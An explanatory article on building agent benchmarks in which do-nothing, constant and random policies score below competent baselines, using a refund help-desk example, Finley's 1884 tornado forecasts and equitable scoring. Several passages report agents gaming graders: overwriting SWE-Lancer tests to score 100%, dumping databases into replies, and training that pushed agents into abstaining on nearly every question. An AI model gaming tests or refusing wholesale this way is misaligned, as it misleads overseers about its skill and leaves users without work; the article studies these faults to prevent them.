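# Designing benchmark environments so that degenerate strategies score below competent baselines

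## What degenerate strategies are and how benchmarks come to reward them

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with an automatic score. People read the score as a measure of some skill, such as fixing software, booking travel or running an experiment. That reading is wrong if an agent can score well without the skill. One way to check is to run a few very small programs through the benchmark as if they were agents, none of which attempts the tasks. One program might return nothing, while another gives the same answer every time. Each follows a *degenerate strategy*, a rule of behaviour that ignores what the task requires and needs none of the skill under test. If such a program beats a serious attempt, the score measures something other than the skill.

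### A help desk with three actions

An *environment* consists of the simulated situation in which an agent works, including its tools and rules, and the program that scores it. In an invented example, an online shop tests an agent on 100 cases, each a support ticket from a customer who wants a refund. For each ticket, the agent can look up the order and read the shop's refund rules before it resolves the ticket by paying, declines it, or escalates it to a human. The environment also holds a hidden state that the agent never sees, which here is the correct action and amount for every ticket. A grader compares the agent's work with the hidden state and passes or fails the ticket. The aggregate score is the share of tickets that pass.

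Real test suites look much like this. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists refunds, cancellations and escalations as typical of a customer-support suite. It also distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. A language model with tools is a policy, and so is a two-line script.

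### The usual degenerate strategies

Most of them fit in a line:

- Return nothing and change nothing. This is the *do-nothing policy*, or no-op.
- Send the same text whatever the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) did this on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges chatbot answers, and a constant reply reached a win rate of 86.5% even after the benchmark's correction for length.
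- Always concede. In a negotiation this means accepting any offer; at the help desk, paying every customer whatever they ask for.
- Always escalate.
- Always refuse: decline every ticket, or answer "I don't know" to every question.
- Give a very wide answer. Asked for a range that contains the true value, name one so wide that it can hardly miss.
- List every possible answer, which works if the grader only searches the reply for the right string. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by dumping the whole database into its reply.

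Always conceding, always escalating and always refusing are *constant policies*, since they take the same action in every case.

A *heuristic baseline* is also a short script without a language model, but it uses the available information sensibly. At the help desk, it might pay if the order is under 30 days old and costs less than $100, decline if the order is older, and escalate the rest. *FM-Bench* (2026), a simulation of running a football club, has a more elaborate scripted manager that keeps wages below 60% of revenue, sells players older than 32 and rotates tired ones. It has the same tools and budgets as the AI agents and can't see the hidden state. The benchmark also includes an idle policy and a random one, and the random policy scores below the idle one. A designer who tests only random behaviour can therefore set the minimum score to beat too low.

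Degenerate strategies also differ from exploits that tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive whose contents an agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could swap in a test that always passes and score 100%. A do-nothing policy changes no test files, so the grader runs as designed but still gives the wrong verdict. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score can be misleading even when the agent has no strategy. In one of their cases, an empty submission received full credit, a fault that searching transcripts for signs of cheating would not reveal.

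The line between degenerate strategies and exploits is not always clear. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to imitate a program for comparing software version numbers. The agent probed the program, found that it reported success for every input, and wrote a replacement that did the same. The grader gave full reward because it checked only agreement with the broken original. The submitted program is a constant policy, but the agent found it by investigating. The constant reply on AlpacaEval is closer to an exploit, because the researchers set out to cheat the judge.

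### Four routes to a high score

Zhu and colleagues name two conditions that a sound benchmark has to meet. *Task validity* holds if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target skill. *Outcome validity* holds if the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. When a degenerate strategy scores high, the benchmark lacks task validity if the strategy solved the tasks without the skill, and outcome validity if the grader reported success on tasks the strategy didn't solve.

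A benchmark can reward a degenerate strategy when its *case mix*, the share of cases for which each action is right, is lopsided. Suppose the shop drew its tickets from complaints that had already gone badly, so that 70 of the 100 need a human. Always escalating then scores 70%. An agent that reads every ticket and gets two thirds of each kind right scores about 67%, so it ranks below a script that escalates everything unread. The grader is correct, since those 70 tickets did need a human, but the benchmark lacks task validity. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) describes a small benchmark of public-policy cases with four possible recommendations: implement, modify, pilot or block. Always recommending a pilot would have been right for 77.8% of the cases in an earlier, unbalanced set. It is right for 25% now that there are 24 cases for each recommendation.

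**Some metrics count only one kind of error.** Even if the tickets are balanced, the shop may worry mainly about fraud and report only the percentage of tickets needing a human that the agent escalated. An agent that always escalates would then score 100% while sending the human staff every routine refund, which the metric doesn't count. This breaks outcome validity, because the agent gets a perfect score without doing the job. The choice of metric can reverse a result. *CoupVisor* (2026) tested an adviser for Coup, a bluffing card game in which players may challenge each other's claims. Never challenging raised accuracy to 0.82, above the adviser's own, but reduced the F1 score for challenges to zero. That F1 score combines the share of the player's challenges that were justified with the share of possible justified challenges that the player made.

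Very wide answers benefit in the same way. If the help desk asked for a range for the refund due and checked only that it contained the true amount, "between $0 and $1 million" would get a perfect score. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark in which agents measure the thermal properties of materials, also penalizes width. Its score is the width of the range plus, if the true value falls outside, 40 times the gap, with both measured on a logarithmic scale; lower is better. For a true value of 0.70, the range 0.68–0.72 scores 0.025 and the range 0.35–1.40 scores 0.60, though a plain count of hits would rate them equally because both contain the true value. A narrow range that misses the true value, 1.15–1.25, scores 8.66.

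The general remedy is to include cases that punish the opposite mistake. About 30% of the tasks in *SciResearch-Eval* are *control cases*, in which the equipment has no faults and an agent gains nothing by suspecting everything. While testing when Claude should search the web, Anthropic learned that a test covering only questions that call for a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory.

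**Some graders accept an unchanged state.** Many graders compare the final database with the expected one. At the help desk, a correct refund adds a payment and a correct escalation adds an entry to the human queue, but a correct refusal changes nothing. If 30 tickets deserve a refusal, the do-nothing policy passes all 30, even though those customers never get a reply. An agent that returns nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks this way. Graders that read text can have the same flaw. For WebArena tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", a language-model judge accepted an empty reply. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biobank in which agents look for drug targets, includes a world with nothing to find and gives 15 points there for naming no target. Its scorer treats a missing submission as an empty one, and six of the eight runs that earned those points had made no submission.

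If the task is only to leave the order alone, the silent agent has solved it without any skill, and task validity fails. If the agent owes the customer a decision, it hasn't solved the task, and outcome validity fails. Zhu and colleagues introduce the τ-bench fault as a failure of task validity but later list it under their outcome checks. The second reading seems better for a help desk, and it suggests fixing the benchmark by grading the decision itself. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026), a set of environments for Indian office and consumer tasks, does this for an online shop's support tickets. An agent that declines a request must also give the right reason code, so it fails if it declines without reading the order.

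Anthropic is right to recommend partial credit, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fumbles the refund is better than one that fails immediately. But partial credit becomes a problem when some of the points require no work. Suppose the shop benchmark gives 20 points for a well-formed record, 20 for a courteous reply, 20 for a tidy log and 40 for the right action. An agent that submits a well-formed record with a canned apology and a tidy log earns 60 on every ticket without deciding any of them. The score then lacks outcome validity, at least for anyone who reads 60 as "mostly solved".

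Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found almost exactly this in ComtradeBench, where agents fetch and clean trade records from an unreliable data service. An empty data file with proper metadata and an orderly log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. The grader checked the number of records against the agent's own count but never compared the records with the correct data. In pilot runs for *OmniStepBench* (2026), a language-model judge also sometimes gave points to empty outputs and to runs that had done no real work. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for microscope image analysis, tested for this problem by submitting a report that described a complete analysis but included no files. The report scored zero on every task.

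### The discrimination test

A single comparison, the *discrimination test*, can reveal all four faults. It requires a reference solution to score above a heuristic baseline, and the baseline to score above every degenerate strategy, each by a sufficient margin. The *reference solution*, or oracle, is a known correct solution or a policy with access to the hidden state, and it shows that the tasks can be solved. The baseline must beat each degenerate strategy's *ceiling*, the highest score that strategy can reach in the environment. For a constant policy, designers can often calculate the ceiling from the case mix before running anything. Weston and colleagues ran a check of this kind on every family of tasks before they tested any models.

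A benchmark can rank a competent baseline above a degenerate strategy by a margin too small to mean much. In Shu's balanced benchmark, a conventional policy memo gets the recommendation exactly right 47.9% of the time, against 25% for always recommending a pilot without reading the case. Most of that gap disappears in the headline score, which also gives credit for near matches and other qualities. The memo scores 0.530 and the constant policy 0.505.

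### Leaderboards and training

A high score for a degenerate strategy changes what every other score on a leaderboard means. If always escalating gets 70%, a model with 75% has shown five points of judgement, and two models at 74% and 76% may differ only by luck. A heuristic baseline near the top is just as bad a sign. On ComtradeBench, two frontier models each scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8, partly because the software around the models did the difficult steps for them. When Zhang and colleagues had the models do those steps and graded the records against the truth, the scores of eight models that had looked alike ranged from 0.974 to zero.

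Degenerate strategies matter more when a benchmark is used for training. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score, and nothing in that process favours the intended skill over an easier way to earn the same points. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for abstaining. When the abstention reward was zero, the agent's accuracy was 0.493. When it was 0.05, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions and its accuracy was 0.000.

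The agent scored 0.05 a question by refusing, when answering could have scored about 0.49. An optimiser can therefore get stuck on refusing even in an environment that scores competent play far above refusal and comfortably passes a discrimination test. The starting point made a large difference. An agent that had first learned from a stronger model's searches didn't collapse, even with an abstention reward of 0.20. It refused 24% of questions and kept an accuracy of 0.488.

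*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains one way a model can get stuck. Under the paper's scoring rule, a help-desk agent would get +1 for a correct decision, −4.5 for a wrong one and 0 for escalating. An agent that is right 60% of the time loses an average of 1.2 points per ticket it decides, so training makes it less willing to decide in general. That willingness is partly shared across tickets, so it also falls on the easy ones, where the agent is right 90% of the time and would gain an average of 0.45 points each. Once the agent almost never decides, the learning signal from the reward fades. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, fades by the same factor, so very little pulls the agent back.

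Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.2 towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. In their experiments with language models, within ten training steps the rule made the models stop answering questions they could still solve. They propose removing abstention from training. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and a separate rule scores that confidence for accuracy. Escalation happens only at deployment, when the stated confidence falls below a threshold.

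## Calculating the highest score a constant strategy can get

A constant policy takes the same action in every case, so its average score depends only on how often each kind of case occurs and how many points the grader gives that action in each.

Let *s* be the hidden state of a case, which at the help desk is the correct action for a ticket. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of cases in that state, so that these shares make up the case mix, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the points the grader awards for action *a* in state *s*. A policy that takes action *a* every time has an expected score of

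*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

and the ceiling for constant policies is the largest of these values:

*C* = maxₐ *V*(*a*)

In the lopsided help desk example, 70 of the 100 tickets need a human. If 20 of the other 30 deserve a refund and 10 deserve a refusal, and the grader gives one point for the right action and nothing otherwise, then always escalating scores an average of 0.70, always refunding 0.20 and always declining 0.10. *C* is therefore 0.70.

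When the total is a plain average over cases, no policy that ignores the ticket can have an expected score above *C*. For example, a policy that randomly escalates half the tickets, pays a third and declines the rest has an expected score equal to a weighted average of the three constant strategies' scores (0.43 here), which can't exceed the highest of the three. A random policy can still beat *C* on a single run by luck.

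### What moves the ceiling

With one point per right answer, *C* is the share of cases in the most common class. If there are *K* classes, its minimum is 1/*K*, which it reaches only when the classes are equal in size. A generator that picks each ticket's class at random with equal odds usually produces classes of unequal size. In a batch of 30 tickets, the largest of three classes usually has 12 or 13, so *C* is around 0.42 for that batch. The designer should therefore calculate *C* by counting the cases actually in the test.

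Payoffs can matter more than the mix. The shop might give half a point for a needless escalation, on the grounds that the human will sort it out. Always escalating then scores 0.85 on the original tickets and 0.67 on a balanced set. No case mix can bring it under 0.5, because escalating earns at least half a point on every ticket, and reaching 0.5 would mean removing every ticket that needs a human. If a needless escalation instead costs a point, always escalating falls to 0.40 on the original tickets and −0.33 on the balanced ones, where always paying becomes an equal-best constant at 0.33. (The right size for that penalty depends on what a human's time costs.)

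Some benchmarks score groups of cases against a threshold instead of averaging over cases. Suppose a benchmark covers many shops, counts a shop as solved if the agent gets at least 60% of its tickets right, and reports the share of shops solved. If 70% of the tickets in each shop need a human, always escalating solves every shop, but it would solve none if the threshold were 80%. A test of reliability can also favour constant policies, for example by counting a ticket only if the agent passes it on three separate attempts. An agent with an independent 75% chance of passing each attempt drops to 42%, while always escalating does the same thing each time and stays at 70%. For scores like these, the designer has to run the full calculation for each constant policy and take the highest result as *C*.

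### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes. With *K* classes, a constant policy gets every case right in one class and every case wrong in the others, so it scores 1/*K* whatever the case mix. At the help desk, which has three kinds of ticket, always escalating scores 0.33. The agent that gets two thirds of each kind right scores 0.67, even though its ordinary accuracy was lower than that of always escalating.

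F1 behaves differently. It applies to yes/no questions, such as whether a ticket needs a human, and *Never mind the metrics* (2022) gives it as 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* counts the correct "yes" answers and *b* and *c* count the two kinds of error. If a share *q* of *n* cases is positive, always answering "yes" gives *qn* correct answers, (1 − *q*)*n* false alarms and no misses. F1 is then

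2*q* / (2*q* + 1 − *q*) = 2*q* / (1 + *q*)

Always answering "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.18 when a tenth of the cases are positive, 0.67 when half are and 0.89 when four fifths are. Always answering "no" scores 0. The highest score a constant strategy can get therefore depends on which class the designer calls positive, and it is high when that class is the common one. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall* (2025) includes a version of F1 that doesn't depend on the case mix, but always answering "yes" still gets 2/3 on it.

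For always escalating, the calculations come out as follows.

| Score | 70 escalate, 20 pay, 10 decline | Equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy, with half credit for needless escalation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| F1 for "needs a human" | 0.82 | 0.50 |

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The problem predates AI benchmarks. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%.

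Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Anyone who always said "no tornado" would have been right on the other 2,752, or 98.2%.

The gap of 44 forecasts arises because Finley issued 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, each correct warning adds one right answer and each false alarm takes one away, so warnings raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In Murphy's monthly table, one group of forecasts met this standard. Among the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of 10 warnings were right, and Finley scored 98.6%, against 97.5% for always saying "no tornado". The pooled total does not show this, which is a good reason to calculate a ceiling for each environment in a suite as well as for the whole suite.

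Later in 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score. Imagine that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the forecasts and that someone who ignores the weather makes the rest, saying "tornado" at a fixed rate *r*. When a tornado occurs, the pair will have forecast it with probability *i* + (1 − *i*)*r*. When none occurs, they will have given a false alarm with probability (1 − *i*)*r*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *i*. Peirce's score is therefore the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

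28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's score of 0.523 is what one would expect if an oracle had made 52% of the forecasts and a guesser the other 48%. The score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Always saying "no tornado" makes both rates 0, and always saying "tornado" makes both 1, so both constant strategies score 0. For two classes, the score is a rescaled balanced accuracy, with 0.523 corresponding to a balanced accuracy of 0.761 and 0 to 0.5.

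| Score | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Always "tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| F1 | 0.371 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Gilbert's corrected score | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |

Gilbert's own remedy was to subtract the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both the number of correct tornado warnings and the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed, then divide the first result by the second. This gives constant forecasts the same score as Peirce's method does, but gives Finley's forecasts a considerably different one. Fixing the score of unskilled policies therefore doesn't determine how much credit skilled ones should get.

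### Equitable scores

In 1992 the meteorologists Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy turned this property into the definition of an *equitable* score. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) restates the definition's two requirements. The score must give all constant and all random forecasts the same expected value, usually zero. It must also be a weighted sum of the four counts (hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives), with weights that depend only on the share of positive cases.

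The first requirement matters because, if two unskilled forecasters have different expected scores, a forecaster with some skill can score between them and rank below a guesser. This can happen with F1. Suppose half the cases are positive and an agent detects half of them, with false alarms on a tenth of the negatives. The agent has some skill, but its F1 is 0.625, while always answering "yes" scores 0.667. Hogan and colleagues note that such a forecaster could improve its score by giving up its method and guessing.

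The two requirements lead almost directly to Peirce's score. Let *p* be the share of positive cases, and let *H*, *F*, *M* and *N* be the points for a hit, a false alarm, a miss and a correct negative. Three conditions have to hold:

- Always "yes" scores zero: *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F* = 0.
- Always "no" scores zero: *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N* = 0.
- A perfect forecaster scores one: *pH* + (1 − *p*)*N* = 1.

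The three equations have four unknowns, but one unknown is redundant. The numbers of positive and negative cases are fixed, so points can be moved between the weights without changing any total, and *N* can be set to zero. Then *M* is also zero, *H* is 1/*p* and *F* is −1/(1 − *p*). In Finley's data, a hit earns about 55 points and a false alarm loses about 1.02. The average over 2,803 forecasts is again 0.523. Apart from changes of scale and starting point, no other score meets both requirements.

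These weights form a payoff table *u*(*a*, *s*) that gives every action the same *V*(*a*) in the ceiling formula. A benchmark designer can use them as the points the grader awards.

The weights have a drawback when one class is rare. One more hit would have raised Finley's Peirce score by 0.020, while one more false alarm would have lowered it by only 0.0004. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* points out that the score then depends almost entirely on the hit rate. It also encourages false alarms, because a warning raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above the average of 1.8%. A forecaster could therefore raise the expected score with warnings that are wrong 97 times in 100.

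Rare classes also make the score volatile. The 0.549 hit rate is based on only 51 tornadoes, so its standard error is about 0.07. In the help desk case, the result on one of the 10 refusals moves balanced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while the result on one of the 70 escalations moves it by 0.5. Kluepfel's slides on scoring at the US National Weather Service report that small samples gave volatile scores when the service started to compute the weights from whatever sample of forecasts a user had selected. The service added a "delta value" to steady the scores, and the slides raise the possibility of going back to long-run weather records for the weights. A benchmark designer can solve the problem more easily by writing more cases of the rare class.

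Some alternative scores stay informative when events are rare, but only with a lot of data. Hogan and colleagues give an example for two of these scores, using an event that occurs 2% of the time. Random forecasts should have an expected score of zero, but they average about −0.5 with 1,000 forecasts, and it takes more than 25,000 to shrink that error to −0.01. Gilbert's corrected score has a milder version of this problem. Random forecasts average slightly above zero on it, even though meteorologists now call it the "equitable threat score".

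The first requirement also conflicts with the usual aim of using a *proper* score when an agent states a probability. A proper score is one whose expected value is best when the agent reports its true belief. According to slides on forecast scoring by Jolliffe and Stephenson, no proper score is equitable. For example, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If a share *q* of cases is positive, always stating *c* gives an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)², which is lowest when *c* = *q*. When an environment scores stated probabilities this way, unskilled answers don't all get the same score, so the designer has to work out the best constant and use its score as the ceiling.

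### Skill scores

A designer who doesn't want to change the metric can rescale it instead. A *skill score* measures how far a policy gets from a reference policy towards perfection:

skill = (*S* − *S*_ref) / (*S*_perfect − *S*_ref)

Here *S* is the policy's score, *S*_ref is the reference's score, and *S*_perfect is the best possible score. With the constant ceiling as the reference, every constant strategy has a skill of zero or less. A help-desk model with 75% accuracy has a skill of (0.75 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 0.17, and the agent that gets two thirds of each kind of ticket right has a skill of −0.11. The conventional memo in Shu's policy benchmark, which scored barely higher than always recommending a pilot, has a skill of 0.05.

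The skill score depends heavily on the reference. DTC's *METplus Practical Session Guide (Version 5.0)*, a manual for forecast-checking software, lists three common choices: random forecasts, the long-run climate and persistence, which means predicting that present conditions will continue. Finley's accuracy on the same 2,803 forecasts gives a skill of −44/51, or −0.86, against always saying "no tornado", and +0.36 against random forecasts that call for a tornado as often as he did. The best constant strategy is the better reference for this test, because a comparison with a random policy that chooses each action as often as the agent does ignores the constant's advantage.

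Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, also objects that a perfect score is often unattainable for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. If a tenth of the help desk's tickets are so ambiguous that nobody could get them right, the best possible agent scores 90% and its skill is only 0.67. Using the reference solution's measured score as *S*_perfect helps only if that solution has access to the same information as the agent, because a solution that reads the hidden state would score 100% even on the ambiguous tickets.

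Skill scores can also be biased in small samples. Wheatcroft uses squared error to compare two forecasting systems that are equally accurate on average. The expected skill of one over the other should be zero, but over *N* forecasts it is −2/(*N* − 2), or −0.25 for ten forecasts. Wheatcroft favours the plain difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. The bias comes from dividing by a noisy reference score, so it doesn't affect the help-desk figures above, where the case mix fixes the reference exactly. It would affect skill scores calculated by dividing by a scripted baseline's score from a handful of runs.

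### Policies that read a little

Equal classes and an equitable score prevent constant strategies from scoring well, but a policy that looks at one irrelevant feature still can. Suppose a benchmark pools 100 tickets from each of two shops, and 90 tickets from the first shop need a human but only 10 from the second do. The pooled set is balanced, so every constant strategy has an accuracy of 0.5 and a Peirce score of 0. A script that escalates everything from the first shop and nothing from the second, without reading any tickets, has an accuracy of 0.9 and a Peirce score of 0.8. Within either shop, its Peirce score is 0. Hamill and Juras (2006) warn that several standard weather scores, including the equitable threat score, can misestimate skill.

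The ceiling formula extends to this case. For policies that see only a feature *x*, such as the shop's name or the length of the ticket, the highest expected score is

*C*ₓ = Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*x*, *s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

where *p*(*x*, *s*) is the share of cases with that feature and that hidden state. The policy picks the best action for each value of *x*, and for the two shops this gives 0.9. A designer can run the sum for every feature that ought to be irrelevant. If *x* takes a different value for nearly every ticket, though, the formula describes a policy that has memorised the answers, so it is only informative for features with few values.

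In a game or a simulation that runs for many steps, nobody can list the features in advance. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) instead samples simple policies and looks at how their scores are spread. The environments are rings of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which change at every step according to a fixed rule. The agent sits on one cell, sees nearby cells, and can move or change the cell it is on. It earns more when there are more 1s nearby. Hernández-Orallo wrote a language with six instructions, generated 1,900 random programs of up to 20 instructions, and ran each for 300 steps. Another 100 policies acted at random.

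The scores of random policies were a poor guide to what simple programs could score. Under rule 184, the random policies averaged 0.49 with little spread, while the programs ranged from 0.01 to 0.99.

Hernández-Orallo condenses each distribution into an *environment response curve*, which plots score against difficulty. The difficulty of coming within a given distance of the best score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of programs one must draw for an even chance that at least one gets that close. Shorter programs are more likely to be drawn. Under rule 110, matching the best program had a difficulty of 8.9, or about 480 draws. Getting three quarters of the way from the average score to the best had a difficulty of only 3.1, or about nine draws.

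When Hernández-Orallo sampled 9,500 programs, the best score under rule 110 rose from 0.74 to 0.81, which raised the three-quarters mark from about 0.70 to 0.75. Reaching that mark now took around 470 draws. Under rule 164, the best score stayed at 0.50.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, apply the same idea to environments that researchers have used to compare learning algorithms. They tested three small neural-network designs on five classic control tasks, giving 10,000 networks of each design random weights and running each network for 20 episodes without training. In CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks reached the score that counts as solving the task. If a share *p* of random policies succeeds, the chance that at least one of *N* does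 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 3%, a set of 100 random networks has a 95% chance of including at least one that solves CartPole, which supports Oller and colleagues' description of the task as trivial.

The highest score found in MountainCarContinuous, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, depends on which kind of network is tried. The task counts as solved at 90 points. The best of 10,000 networks without a hidden layer scored 0, so a designer who tried only those would have set the ceiling at zero. The best network with one hidden layer scored 44, and the best with two scored 96.1. Adding a constant input to each neuron in the design with two hidden layers lowered the best score to 74.2.

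A hand-picked list of degenerate strategies gives only a lower bound on the highest score an unskilled policy can get, because the list may omit the best one. The list also doesn't show how far that bound is below the true maximum. Constant policies are an exception when there are few actions, because the designer can test every one.

The top score among 10,000 sampled policies is partly luck, since the winner may have been given easy episodes, so the designer should rerun that policy on fresh episodes before treating its score as a bound. Picking a network by its score is also a crude form of learning, so the winner is no longer quite unskilled. For a leaderboard of finished models, the typical random policy is arguably the fairer comparison. The best of the sample matters more for training, because the optimiser also searches for high-scoring policies.

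A low score from random policies proves little, because when good policies are rare, a random sample contains mostly bad ones. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) ran 10,000 random networks on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. In the tasks whose score distributions they plot, no network came near the top average score, though a standard learning algorithm solved all the tasks, with some help in the hardest case. The study also tested two formulas that turn the scores of random policies into a single measure of difficulty. One formula rated a two-joint arm as easier than a one-joint arm when agents were rewarded for getting closer to the target, and the other did so when they were rewarded only for reaching it. Trained agents found the two-joint arm harder in both cases. The score distributions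 showed the correct order both times, so a designer would do better to publish the histogram than a number derived from it.

### The objection from realistic case mixes

Lowering the highest score a constant strategy can get usually means balancing or reweighting the cases, so the score no longer reflects how often each kind of case occurs in practice. This can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose that 2% of a shop's refund requests are fraudulent. Agent A catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 20% of honest customers, while Agent B catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.85 to 0.80. But in 1,000 real requests, A catches 18 of the 20 frauds and wrongly flags 196 honest customers, while B catches 12 and wrongly flags 10, so most shops would want B.

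Plain accuracy on the real mix isn't much use either. B scores 98.2% there, and a script that never flags anyone scores 98.0%.

The usual reply, which is nearly as old as Finley's forecasts, is to report results for each class separately and let readers apply their own weights. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who had proposed another score for Finley's forecasts, argued in 1888 that averaging the success rates of unlike classes of prediction produced nothing of value. The following year H. H. Clayton published a full table, which Murphy reproduces, for 154 forecasts made at Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts. The forecasters named the right kind of weather 106 times, while always saying "fair" would have been right 103 times. They predicted 13 of the 17 spells of rain but only 2 of the 10 of snow. They had real skill with rain, but the total barely reflects it because most of the weather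 was fair.

Results by class can also be used to predict performance on other mixes. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to predict precision, the share of an agent's "yes" answers that are correct, from its hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the ratio of positive to negative cases. A shop can therefore test the two fraud agents on requests that are half fraudulent and calculate that precision on the real mix is 8% for A and 55% for B. The balanced test also measures the hit rate much more precisely, because it contains 500 frauds and a realistic sample contains only 20.

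The reply assumes that an agent behaves the same way within each class when the mix changes, but a good agent might not. It should want stronger evidence before accusing anybody if it knows fraud is rare, and it may reasonably become more suspicious after finding fraud in half its tickets. The cases within a class can also differ if the designer filled out the rare class with invented frauds that are easier to spot than real ones. A second, smaller test on the natural mix would show whether the rates hold. Never flagging would score 98% on that test, so that ceiling should be printed next to the results.

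## Running scripted policies through an environment before testing models

When a constant policy's score depends only on the mix of cases, a designer can calculate it. But an agent that runs a shop for a month or plans a series of experiments changes its own situation at every step, so the designer has to run each scripted policy to find its score. Scripts cost almost nothing to run, and if the designer runs them before testing any models, there is still time to change the task when a script scores too well. Changing it later would mean discarding the models' results.

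### The procedure

1. Write the policies: a do-nothing policy, every constant policy, a random policy, a heuristic baseline and a reference solution.
2. Run them through the interface that the models will use, with the same tools, step limits and grader.
3. Check the order. The reference must beat the heuristic, and the heuristic must beat every degenerate strategy by a minimum gap chosen in advance.
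4. Check that this gap is larger than chance differences between runs, and that any pass mark is at least that far from the nearest script.
5. If a check fails, change the task, the case mix or the payoffs, and run all the scripts again.

Suppose the help desk's heuristic gets 80% of the refund tickets right, 90% of the refusals and 70% of the escalations. On the original tickets, 70% of which need escalation, the heuristic scores 74% and always escalating scores 70%. If the designer required a gap of 10 points, the environment fails the test. After the designer balances the three types of ticket, the heuristic scores 80% and always escalating scores 33%.

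The second step matters because a tool can prevent errors that the agent is supposed to avoid. In some versions of an experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a separate module refuses any booking that its records mark as a violation. With the module in place, a script that has no memory and books everything scored 1.00. The score then measures whether the module's records are correct, as the paper acknowledges. A designer who had run the script only in the version without the module would have missed this.

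*CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of 40 construction-finance tasks, replays the correct sequence of actions five times before any model runs. Every replay succeeded, which shows that the tasks are solvable and the environment is repeatable. A do-nothing policy scored 0 on all 40 tasks. This result rules out only one script, so it is not enough to confirm the paper's claim that no task is solvable by accident. A script that prepared every payment it could find might score above 0.

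Bathla tests three scripts that read nothing: one returns an empty answer, one always refuses and one always gives the majority answer. None is allowed to solve more than 25% of the tasks. On 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant-payment system, the first two solved none and the third solved 2. On the public tasks about GST, India's goods and services tax, a careless script that reads everything but makes two slips exceeds the limit, scoring 80%. That script isn't degenerate, but its slips make it fail only a fifth of the public tasks. According to Bathla's results note, the check holds only on the private sets.

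Designers have some choice in how good the heuristic should be. *AhaBench* (2026), in which an agent stocks and sells products for up to a simulated year, includes two scripts that a designer could reasonably call competent. One follows hand-written operating rules and makes an average profit of $17.50. The other follows a routine that its designers developed from earlier runs of the simulator, and makes $1,365. Both stop early, after 20 days without a successful order. A model that earned $500 would beat the first script but lose to the second, so "beats a simple heuristic" means little unless the designer publishes the heuristic.

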